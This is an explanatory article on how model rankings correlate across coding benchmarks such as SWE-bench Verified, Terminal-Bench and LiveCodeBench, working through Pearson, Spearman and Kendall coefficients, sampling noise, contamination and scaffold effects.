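# Do coding benchmarks measure one ability? How model rankings correlate across benchmarks and question types

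## Coding benchmarks and how two rankings are compared

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with an automatic way to mark each answer. Companies and academic groups run large language models on these tasks and rank the models by the share they solve. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) cites a review that counted 156 of these benchmarks, 86 of which test the writing of code. Models tend to rank similarly across benchmarks, even when the tasks appear to have little in common.

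That resemblance raises the question of whether coding benchmarks all measure one ability. Answering it requires some knowledge of what the tasks involve and a way to measure how similar two rankings are.

### What the tasks look like

The simplest tasks require the model to write a single short function. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems of this kind. The model receives the first line of a Python function and a short English description of what the function should do, and it writes the rest. In one of the easiest problems, the function adds 1 to each number in a list. A program then runs the function against unit tests, which check whether it gives the right output for a known input. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function must pass all of them.

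Contest problems are harder to solve, though the finished program is still short. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) collected 612 problems from three programming competition websites. One problem gives a list of positive integers and asks how many times the most frequent values occur in total. In the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, the values 3 and 4 each occur twice, so the answer is 2 + 2 = 4. LiveCodeBench also includes other question types built from the same problems, such as repairing a faulty program or predicting a program's output.

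Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives the model a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code as it stood before the fix. The model must change that code to solve the problem. In one task, from the web framework Django, the login function looks up a user in the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The official fix adds a check that makes the function return early. Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, determine whether a change passes. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, according to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older collection, SWE-bench, with three engineers assigned to each task, and 500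 were kept.

Of those 500 repairs, 161 need only a line or two. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be closer to professional work. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and its reference solutions average 107 lines across four files. Their sample task comes from Open Library, a project that aims to give every published book a web page. The model must add Google Books as a fallback source of book data when Amazon has no record, and must skip any book for which Google returns more than one match. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an audit judged about 30% of those tasks broken.

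Terminal-Bench tests models on tasks done at the command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each has a written instruction, an isolated computing environment, a set of tests and a worked solution, and typical tasks include compiling code, configuring a system and training a model. Such realism can make tasks unreliable. In *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor*, Merrill and Shaw (2025) explain that YouTube kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution to the version 1.0 task download-youtube could work one day and fail the next. They released version 2.0 partly to remove such tasks. The current instructions for running Terminal-Bench use version 4.1.0.

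*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) contains 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model must work out what a function returns for a given input, or find an input that yields a given output. Neither task requires it to write a program. One function strips every "a" from the end of a string and then every "e" from the end of what remains. Given "xxxxaaee", it returns "xxxxaa", because the string ends in "e" and the first step removes nothing. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, incorrectly answered "xxxx".

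### What goes into a score

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves in a single attempt. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Chen and colleagues therefore sampled many answers per problem. If *c* of a model's *n* answers to a problem are correct, the estimated pass@1 for that problem is *c/n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all problems. A single answer from their model Codex had a 0.9 chance of being correct on a problem that required adding 1 to each number in a list, and a 0.005 chance on one that required undoing a simple letter-shuffling code.

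The same paper defines pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds:

$$\text{pass@}k = \text{average over problems of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. With 3 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 0.92. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same *k*.

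On SWE-bench or Terminal-Bench, a model also needs a scaffold, the software that lets it read files, run commands and submit an answer. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a standard scaffold, Terminus 2, which *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes as a loop in which the model sends keystrokes to a terminal session that stays open, reads the output, and decides what to type next. Researchers call the model and scaffold together an agent, and the score measures the agent rather than the model alone. Deng and colleagues tried a second scaffold, Agentless, but dropped it because it worked poorly on changes spread over several files.

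The spending limit can also change how models rank. In the main results, which used one scaffold for every model, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% of the public tasks and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting solved 41.8%. In a further set of runs that capped each attempt at two dollars, GPT-5 fell to 25.9% and Sonnet 4 to 17.6%, reversing their order.

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand to avoid it, because Codex had trained on a large part of the public code on GitHub, which already included solutions to existing problem sets. Every LiveCodeBench problem carries the date of its contest, so Jain and colleagues could compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training data ended. Scores for several models dropped sharply at about that point. One of DeepSeek's models,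 for instance, did much worse on problems published after August 2023, just before its release.

The evidence of contamination is more direct for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a fragment of the Django report about missing usernames, and the model reproduced the official fix, down to the exact condition in the new line. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the set, and all three could reproduce the fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Contamination complicates comparisons of rankings because it can raise a model's score on one benchmark but not another, or on both if the same public code leaked into both.

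### Why agreement needs explaining

Coding benchmarks test different tasks, such as writing a function from a description, finding the faulty line in a large project, and tracing a string through two operations. If the same models do best at all of them, one possible reason is that the tasks depend on a common ability. Another is that models differ in size, age and amount of training, and newer, larger models may have improved at many separate skills. Similarly, taller schoolchildren tend to have larger vocabularies because they tend to be older.

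A training experiment on the coding model CWM gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* reports that adding step-by-step records of running Python programs to the training of a small version raised its score on CRUXEval's output prediction from 44.6% to 73.9%. After a further round of training, its score on SWE-bench Verified was 18.4% with the records and 18.6% without them. So what the model learned from the records helped on one benchmark but not the other. Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure, and a correlation between two rankings is only one piece of evidence about it.

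### Three coefficients

Researchers mostly use one of three numbers to measure how closely two sets of scores agree. Each runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means perfect agreement and values near 0 mean no relation.

Pearson's *r* works on the scores themselves. Write *x* for a model's score on the first benchmark and *y* for its score on the second, with a bar for the average over all models:

$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \; \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

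A model adds to the numerator of *r* if it is above average on both benchmarks or below average on both, and subtracts from it if it is above average on one and below on the other. *r* is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. It captures only the linear part of a relationship, and because it multiplies distances from the average, a single model far from the rest can dominate the result.

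Spearman's rho discards the scores and keeps the ranks. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* for the difference between a model's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rho is Pearson's *r* computed on ranks. A lead of one task counts the same as a lead of thirty points, which reduces the effect of outliers but also means that trivial gaps count as real differences.

Kendall's tau counts pairs. For every pair of models, either both benchmarks prefer the same one (a concordant pair) or they prefer different ones (a discordant pair):

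$$\tau = \frac{\text{concordant pairs} - \text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is the easiest of the three to interpret. A tau of 0.60 means that the benchmarks agree on the order of 80% of model pairs and disagree on 20%. It also ignores the size of a gap, and a discordant pair lowers tau by the same amount whether the two models are adjacent in the ranking or at opposite ends. Tau is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a tau from one study can't be compared directly with a rho from another.

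None of the three shows how high the scores are or how much of each score is luck. For example, the correlation can be perfect even when every model scores within a few points of 90% on one benchmark and 20% on another.

### Six agents on three benchmarks

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) lists the scores of six agents from early 2026 on three mainstream benchmarks, to contrast them with the same agents' much more scattered results in obscure programming languages. The set is small enough to work through by hand. Ranks are in brackets.

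| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6 (1) | 65.4 (2) | 84.7 (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2 (2) | 59.1 (4) | 82.1 (4) |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 78.2 (3) | 75.1 (1) | 84.1 (2) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 (4) | 50.8 (5) | 83.9 (3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3 (5) | 41.8 (6) | 41.2 (6) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0 (6) | 60.0 (3) | 81.5 (5) |

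For example, the rank differences between SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, going down the table, are 0, −2, 1, 1, −1 and 1. Their squares add up to 8, and with six agents the denominator is 6 × 35 = 210, so rho is 1 − (6 × 8)/210, or 0.77. For tau, the two benchmarks rank three of the 15 pairs of agents in opposite orders. SWE-bench Verified ranks Sonnet above both GPT-5.4 xhigh and Kimi, and Haiku above GPT-5.4 mini, while LiveCodeBench reverses all three. The other 12 pairs are concordant, so tau is (12 − 3)/15, or 0.60. Pearson's *r* is about 0.61.

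The same arithmetic for all three pairs of benchmarks gives:

| Pair | rho | tau | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

All nine coefficients are positive, but which pair is closest depends on the coefficient. By rho and tau, it is SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench. By *r*, it is Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench, because Haiku solved 41.2% of LiveCodeBench while every other agent solved more than 81%. Much of the apparent agreement between Terminal-Bench and LiveCodeBench comes from Haiku being the weakest of the six agents on both. Without Haiku, *r* for that pair drops from 0.73 to 0.32, and rho drops from 0.71 to 0.50 because Haiku was one of only two agents with the same rank on both benchmarks.

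With only six agents, a high rho can also arise by chance. Six agents can be ranked in 720 different orders, and if two benchmarks were unrelated, each order would be equally likely. Only 24 of the 720 orders, or 3.3%, give a rho of at least 0.886 or at most −0.886. Including the next possible value, 0.829 in either direction, raises the share to 5.8%. So rho must reach 0.886 to be significant at the conventional 5% level (two-sided), and none of the three does. Unrelated rankings would give a rho at least as far from zero as 0.77 about one time in ten, and at least as far as 0.43 about four times in ten. Six agents, three of them from one company, are too few to show whether the benchmarks are related or unrelated.

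The scores also come from different sources. Sharma and colleagues took most of the SWE-bench Verified figures from the companies that make the models. OpenAI publishes none for GPT-5.4, so for the two GPT-5.4 agents they used figures from the evaluation firm Vals.ai, whose scaffold gives the model only a command line. Some of the differences in the first column may therefore come from the scaffolds.

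### How much of an order is noise

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks someone might have chosen, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a single run in which a model solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, the standard error, meaning the typical size of this chance variation, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is 1.9 percentage points for a model that solves about 78% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It is larger on smaller benchmarks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives 4 points for a model that solves half of HumanEval's 164 problems, and the standard error formula gives 5.2 points for a model that solves 60% of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks.

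The top three scores in the first column, 79.6, 79.2 and 78.2, correspond to 398, 396 and 391 solved tasks. First and third place are seven tasks apart, or 1.4 points, which is less than the standard error of any one of the scores, so these figures do not establish an order among the three agents. Across all six agents, the standard deviation on SWE-bench Verified is only 2.9 points, so luck could account for a good part of the variation used to calculate the correlations.

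Two models can be compared more fairly when their answers to individual tasks are public. Because both are tested on the same easy and hard tasks, much of the noise from the choice of tasks cancels when only the tasks where their results differ are counted. Gu and colleagues estimated this noise at about 1.5 points for each model on CRUXEval and found that it usually shrank when they compared models in pairs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers publish these paired differences, with their standard errors, alongside the scores. Pairing would probably not establish the order here, because a lead of seven tasks would stand out from chance only if the results of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 xhigh differed on no more than about a dozen of the 500 tasks.

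The problem remains even for someone who cares only about these 500 tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) repeatedly ran three models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The same agent's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. The variation persisted when they set the models' sampling temperature to zero, which is the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. They conclude that a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points may be just noise, and advise several independent runs per task.

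All this affects rank correlations too, because ranking treats a gap of any size as a full step. If Sonnet 4.6 had solved six fewer tasks on SWE-bench Verified, it would have ranked just behind GPT-5.4 xhigh, and rho with LiveCodeBench would have been 0.886 instead of 0.77, exactly at the threshold of significance. Other orderings of the top three would lower rho to as little as 0.54. On Terminal-Bench, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini are 0.9 points apart, which is less than one of its 89 tasks, and swapping them raises rho with SWE-bench Verified from 0.43 to 0.66.

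### The whole list and its top

People often consult a ranking to find out which model is best, and a correlation coefficient computed over the whole list can be a poor guide to that. Among the six agents, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench both rank Opus 4.6 first, while Terminal-Bench puts GPT-5.4 xhigh almost ten points ahead of it. Both agents are in the top three on all three benchmarks, and only the remaining member of the top three changes. Measured by how many of their top three agents they share, the benchmarks agree equally well with one another, although rho ranges from 0.43 to 0.77.

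Longer lists make the mismatch worse. Suppose two benchmarks rank twenty models identically from sixth to twentieth place but put the first five in opposite order. The squared rank differences add up to 40, so rho is 1 − 240/7980, or 0.97. Tau is 0.89. Both figures suggest near-perfect agreement, which is accurate for sorting strong models from weak ones. But the two benchmarks disagree about which model is better in every pair among the top five, and the model in first place on one is in fifth place on the other.

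## How far different coding benchmarks agree

Studies with more models or more benchmarks report correlations from slightly below zero to about 0.9. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Some included models released years apart, others included only the newest, and a few compared benchmarks with the preferences of programmers at work.

### A matrix of fifteen benchmarks

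The broadest figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects scores for many models on many benchmarks. It calculated Spearman's rho for every pair of benchmarks, using the models with scores on both, and found a median of 0.73. It also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. According to *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, the newsletter version of the analysis, the median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch's data page swaps these two figures in one passage and gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, while the newsletter gives 15.

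The difference between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. The 0.79 pools all four categories, so it isn't a figure for coding alone. But if coding is typical of the four, a coding benchmark's model rankings agree almost as closely with a mathematics benchmark's as with another coding benchmark's.

Individual entries in the matrix are much less certain than the medians, because Epoch required only five shared models for each pair of benchmarks. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would have a rho of at least 0.90 or at most −0.90 one time in twelve. A median over all 105 pairs of the fifteen benchmarks is steadier, although the same models recur across pairs.

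*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 general capability and safety benchmarks, not coding ones, found that subject matter had even less effect. On average, benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly than benchmarks of different capabilities. Using a language model as the judge predicted similarity between two benchmarks better than measuring the same concept did. Most coding benchmarks mark answers by running tests, so some of their agreement could also come from this shared marking method.

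### HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench in 2024

A model can do relatively better on one benchmark than on another even when their tasks are very similar. Jain and colleagues compared scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with scores on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests per problem. They used 52 models, ranging from one with 1.3 billion parameters to some of the best commercial models of early 2024. Despite this wide range, the correlation was 0.72, compared with over 0.88 between LiveCodeBench's own question types.

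The models fell into two clusters. The first contained the commercial models and the base models (those with only the first, general stage of training), which solved about the same share of problems on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench. The second consisted mainly of open models with further training, which did well on HumanEval+ and much worse on LiveCodeBench. DeepSeek-Instruct 1.3B, for example, solved 60% of HumanEval+ and 26% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. On HumanEval+ it ranked above Command R+, a model roughly a hundred times its size.

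The same pattern appeared among larger models. DeepSeek-Instruct 6.7B and CodeQwen both beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but scored more than 20 points below it on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. DeepSeek-Instruct 33B was 4.3 points behind GPT-4 Turbo on HumanEval+ and 16.2 points behind across all LiveCodeBench code-writing problems.

Jain and colleagues suspected that the models in the second cluster had overfitted to HumanEval, meaning that training had raised their scores on similar problems without a matching gain elsewhere. HumanEval+ scores predicted LiveCodeBench scores well for base and commercial models but poorly for many fine-tuned open models, so the correlation coefficient of 0.72 describes neither cluster well.

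### Repairing projects and working in a terminal

Figures for the agent benchmarks of 2026 come from fewer models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five models with scores on both SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.1. Scores range from 46.4% to 67.7% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 56.4% to 86.6% on Terminal-Bench. The two rankings are almost identical (rho = 0.90) and differ only in the order of two models, which scored 66.1% and 62.1% on SWE-Bench Pro but 80.1% and 81.0% on Terminal-Bench. With only five models, though, even a correlation this high could arise by chance.

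Agreement is weaker among the ten models that *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1. The paper traces most of the disagreement to two models. Kimi K2 ranks fourth on SWE-bench Verified and eighth on Terminal-Bench, while Gemma 4 26B ranks ninth and sixth. Even if the other eight models were in the same relative order on both benchmarks, rho would be no higher than 0.83.

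That study also used tests of base models, built from software engineering tasks, to try to predict how well the finished models would do on each benchmark. Kimi K2 ranked fifth or sixth on these tests and Gemma eighth or ninth, which is closer to their ranks on SWE-bench Verified than to their ranks on Terminal-Bench. This is some evidence that the two models' ranks on SWE-bench Verified were not just due to chance, and that Terminal-Bench depends on something those tests didn't measure.

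Two leading models can also rank in opposite orders on two benchmarks, with large gaps on both. In *Apodex 1.1* (2026), Kimi K3 beats Claude Opus 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 88.3% to 77.3%, but Opus 5 beats Kimi K3 on SWE-bench Verified by 92.2% to 80.8%. The 11.4-point gap on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, is far too large to come from the choice of tasks. Differences in scaffolds could explain part of it, because the table uses the highest score reported for each model where several exist.

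*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks, on a scale where 1 means that changing the scaffold makes no difference to the ranking. Its main data come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which has nine benchmarks ranging from contest programming and software repair to web navigation and customer service. The estimates ran from 0.15 on a web navigation benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. A correlation between two benchmarks that use different scaffolds may therefore partly reflect the difference between the scaffolds.

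They also checked the leaderboard against benchmarks outside it, using Kendall's tau. The results depended on how they combined the nine scores:

| Outside benchmark | Models | Plain average of scores | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

With the plain average, the leaderboard and Terminal-Bench agreed on the order of 16 of the 21 pairs of models. With the adjusted estimate, which is meant to isolate the part of a model's performance that persists across tasks, benchmarks and scaffolds, they agreed on 19. So some of the apparent disagreement came from testing conditions. With only seven models, the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.17 to 0.87 with the plain average and from 0.36 to 0.95 with the adjusted estimate. For SWE-bench Verified, with 20 models, the intervals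 are narrower and both lie well above zero.

Changing how a benchmark is marked can reorder models about as much as switching to another benchmark in the same category. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified, so that some repairs that used to pass now fail. The old and new rankings of 30 agents had a rho of 0.79. UTBoost, another method of adding tests, hardly changed the order, with a rho of 0.98. Epoch's median for two different benchmarks in the same category is also 0.79. The sets of models differ, so the match means little in itself. But the SWE-ABS result shows that a rho of about 0.8 need not mean that two benchmarks test different abilities, because the tasks were the same and only the tests had changed.

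### Repairing code and writing tests for it

Writing unit tests is a different task from fixing bugs. *XREPOTEST* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 14 models write unit tests for functions from real projects. The benchmark has 3,642 functions in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Le and colleagues also had SWE-bench Verified scores for 12 of the models. The lowest score was 22.0% (Llama 3.3 70B) and the highest was 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro). This range is much wider than that of the six agents in the earlier example, which all scored between 73% and 80% on the same benchmark.

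The main measure is the share of functions for which every test in the model's answer runs and passes. Its rank correlation with SWE-bench Verified was 0.59. Pearson's *r* was lower, at 0.44, so the order of the models matched better than the distances between them. Line coverage, the share of a function's lines that the tests run, had a rank correlation of 0.38.

A test can pass without directly calling the function it is meant to check. In one example, a model asked to test a sorting function called doSort wrote a test that called Circle, a different function that uses doSort internally. Le and colleagues therefore also measured the invocation rate, the share of answers that directly call the function under test. The rho between invocation rate and SWE-bench Verified scores was −0.39.

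DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest SWE-bench score of the models and Llama 3.3 had the lowest. On the Go functions, DeepSeek wrote fully passing tests more often (13.9% of the time, against 2.7% for Llama), but Llama called the right function more often (in 98.7% of its answers, against 63.5% for DeepSeek).

Le and colleagues suggest that stronger models may build more complicated tests, which miss the direct call, but they present the negative correlation only as a pattern in 12 models. That caution seems right. Unrelated rankings of 12 models would give a rho at least as far from zero as 0.39 about one time in five, and 0.59 is near the threshold of significance. The SWE-bench scores also come from several published sources and don't all use the same scaffold. The results suggest that the correlation between test writing and bug fixing depends on which property of the tests one scores. They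 are too weak to show that skill at repair makes a model worse at calling the right function.

### Benchmarks and what programmers prefer

Benchmark rankings can be compared with an outside ranking based on people's votes, which isn't itself a coding benchmark in the sense used here because the answers aren't scored automatically. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) released an extension for the code editor VS Code that showed programmers two suggested completions from different models and recorded which one they accepted. Over three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes on ten models.

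To turn votes into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength β and sets the chance that model *i* beats model *j* at

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}}$$

Two models of equal strength each win half the time. The fitted strengths are the ones that best account for all the votes.

The resulting ranking had almost no rank correlation with the rankings from LiveCodeBench (0.10), LiveBench (−0.10) and BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks (−0.15). It correlated more strongly with the rankings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, at 0.62 for coding questions and 0.48 for all questions.

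The rankings may differ because the users wanted something the benchmarks don't test. Most of the votes involved filling a gap in existing code, across 103 programming languages, and a model can be good at contest problems without being good at that. Smaller models such as GPT-4o mini tended to rank higher on the benchmarks than with the users. Speed can't explain the users' preferences, because the extension waited for both completions before showing either.

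The choice of models also affects the correlations. All ten were among the leading models of their time, and five were in a middle tier with similar strengths. Each of the three benchmark comparisons covered eight to ten models. With ten models, rho must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so even the 0.62 falls slightly short. The results show no significant relation between the votes and the benchmarks, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

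*BigCodeArena* (2025), a later voting platform, reports more agreement, with a rho of 0.43 with BigCodeBench and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding questions. Its correlation with WebDev Arena, a voting site for web development, was higher when the tasks matched more closely. It was 0.50 when BigCodeArena's ranking covered all kinds of programming, and 0.68 when it covered only core web tasks.

*EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark from the Copilot Arena team, uses instructions that programmers typed into an editor after highlighting some code. Many are as brief as "fix this". Experienced programmers wrote tests for each request, and a model passes if its edit passes all of them, so scores don't depend on votes. Across the 17 models with scores on both EDIT-Bench and SWE-bench, the Pearson correlation was 0.32. The correlation with Aider Polyglot, an editing benchmark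 made from coding exercises, was 0.24, also across 17 models.

So rankings can differ considerably even when tests rather than votes decide the result. But EDIT-Bench's 540 problems are translations of only 109 original problems into several human languages. If a model tends to get the same result on five translations of a problem, its score is nearly as noisy as one from 109 problems, with a standard error of up to 4.8 points. With only 17 models, a correlation of 0.32 is also compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7.

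### Why the spread of models matters

The correlation between two benchmarks depends partly on the set of models used to calculate it. According to *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), Perlitz and colleagues showed that benchmark agreement changes with which models are compared, how many there are, and whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top.

Suppose a model's score on each benchmark is the sum of two parts. One part, *S*, is shared by both benchmarks and stands for whatever makes a model do well on both. The other part belongs to one benchmark alone. It includes luck as well as any real strength or weakness that only that benchmark picks up. Write the two scores as

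$$X = S + A, \qquad Y = S + B$$

where *A* and *B* are unrelated to *S* and to each other. Let *A* and *B* each have a standard deviation of 10 points, and let *S* have a standard deviation of σ. The two scores vary together only through *S*, so their covariance is σ². Each score has a variance of σ² + 10². Pearson's *r* is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which gives

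$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 100}$$

The correlation is 400/500, or 0.80, for a varied set of models with σ = 20, but only 25/125, or 0.20, for a set of close competitors with σ = 5, even though the benchmarks are the same. The last column of the table below shows how often the benchmarks would put two randomly chosen models in the same order, assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

| Standard deviation of the shared part | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
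|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 20 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 40 | 0.94 | 89% |

The difference between a model's two scores is *X* − *Y* = *A* − *B*, because the shared part cancels. The standard deviation of this difference is about 14 points in every row of the table, whether the correlation is 0.20 or 0.94. That is small compared with the gaps between models in a varied set, so the two benchmarks rank them in mostly the same order, but it is large enough to put close competitors in very different orders.

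Epoch AI cautions that the correlations in its own matrix depend partly on the range of models each benchmark covers. The time-horizon benchmark from the evaluation group METR, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Nearly any test would rank GPT-2 XL below Opus 4.5, so benchmarks that span this many years tend to correlate strongly. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its correlations depend on much smaller differences between models.

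In the formula, the shared part has a large σ for the first kind of benchmark and a small σ for the second. But each correlation uses only the models that the two benchmarks have in common. The older models in METR's benchmark therefore raise its correlation only with other benchmarks that also include old models, and not with Fiction.liveBench, which has no scores for them.

This makes the gap between Epoch's two medians hard to interpret. With benchmark-specific parts of 10 points, a correlation of 0.68 corresponds to a σ of 14.6, and 0.79 corresponds to a σ of 19.4. If pairs of benchmarks in the same category shared a somewhat more varied set of models, that could produce the whole gap even if category made no difference. Differences in spread could also hide a larger effect of category. Separating the two explanations would require comparing all the benchmarks on the same models.

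The formula also helps interpret a result from *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from recordings of terminal sessions that developers had shared online. The researchers tested eight leading models on 200 manually checked tasks and compared the results with the models' published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Pearson's *r* between the two sets of scores was only 0.20, even though both benchmarks consist of command-line work. GPT-5.5 scored nearly 83% on Terminal-Bench but 53.5% on TerminalWorld, where it came sixth. Kimi K2.6 scored 66.7% on Terminal-Bench and came second on TerminalWorld with 57.5%.

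Chu and colleagues conclude that their benchmark measures abilities that Terminal-Bench does not, especially finding and using specialised tools. In 55.3% of failed attempts, the agent never ran a specialised tool that the reference solution used. On one task that required a DjVu document, an agent spent 56 rounds trying to assemble the file by hand, although programs that create such files were already installed.

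The correlation may also be low because the models scored so close together. All eight scored between 49.0% and 62.5% on TerminalWorld, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The standard error of a single score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, though some of that error cancels when models are compared, because they all faced the same tasks. Scaffolds add to the uncertainty, because Chu and colleagues ran all eight models with the Terminus 2 scaffold but took the Terminal-Bench scores from published results. When they ran Claude Opus 4.7 with OpenHands instead, its score fell from 64.8% to 57.3%, even after they excluded failures of the testing software.

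The narrow spread of scores on TerminalWorld doesn't fully explain the weak correlation, because the same eight models ranged from 57.0% to 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, and whatever separated them there did little to separate them on TerminalWorld. Eight models are also too few to establish whether the two benchmarks measure different abilities, since a measured *r* of 0.20 is compatible with a true value from about −0.6 to 0.8. Adding a few much weaker models would probably raise the coefficient, but it would not make Terminal-Bench better at predicting GPT-5.5's score on TerminalWorld.

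## How far question types within one benchmark agree

Comparisons between benchmarks often rely on published scores from different scaffolds and test conditions. Comparing question types within one benchmark avoids most of that problem because the same researchers test the same models. Even so, every pair of the four question types in LiveCodeBench correlates above 0.88, while the average correlation among six types in DevBench, a 2026 code completion benchmark, is 0.44. Much of that gap comes from how the researchers built the question types and calculated the correlations.

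### Four tasks from one contest problem

Jain and colleagues can turn one contest problem into all four of LiveCodeBench's question types. One example is the earlier problem of counting how many times the most frequent values in a list occur in total.

- **Writing code:** the model reads the problem and writes a program.
- **Repair:** the model also sees a program that failed, with the error message or a failing test. In the example, the faulty program finds that the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4 has two most frequent values, but doesn't multiply by how often each occurs.
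- **Output prediction:** the model reads a correct program by a human contestant and works out what it returns for that list.
- **Test output prediction:** the model gets the problem and the list but no program, and must give the answer, 4.

In an earlier version of the paper, Jain and colleagues reported three of the correlations: 0.98 between writing and repair, 0.96 between the two kinds of prediction, and 0.89 between writing code and output prediction. They don't name the coefficient, but the choice makes little difference here, because the published scores of 33 models give a Pearson's *r* of 0.91 and a Spearman's rho of 0.92 between writing code and test output prediction.

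The 0.98 correlation is high partly because the repair score also counts problems that the model solved at the first attempt. The 30 models with both scores averaged 22.5% on writing and 25.9% on repair, so first attempts account for about 87% of the average repair score. The two scores correlate at *r* = 0.99, but the writing score and the points that repair added correlate at only 0.62. For example, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33.9% and 33.0% on writing, but repair added 1.7 points for GPT-4 and 7.7 for Gemini. Most models' gains from repair are small enough for noise to matter, so 0.62 probably understates the true correlation. Even so, the 0.98 is weak evidence that the models that write code best are also best at fixing it.

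The other pairs of question types share problems, though they don't overlap in this way. A model that understands a problem well enough to program a solution can more easily predict the problem's answers. If the contests happen to include many problems of a kind the model knows well, all of its scores rise.

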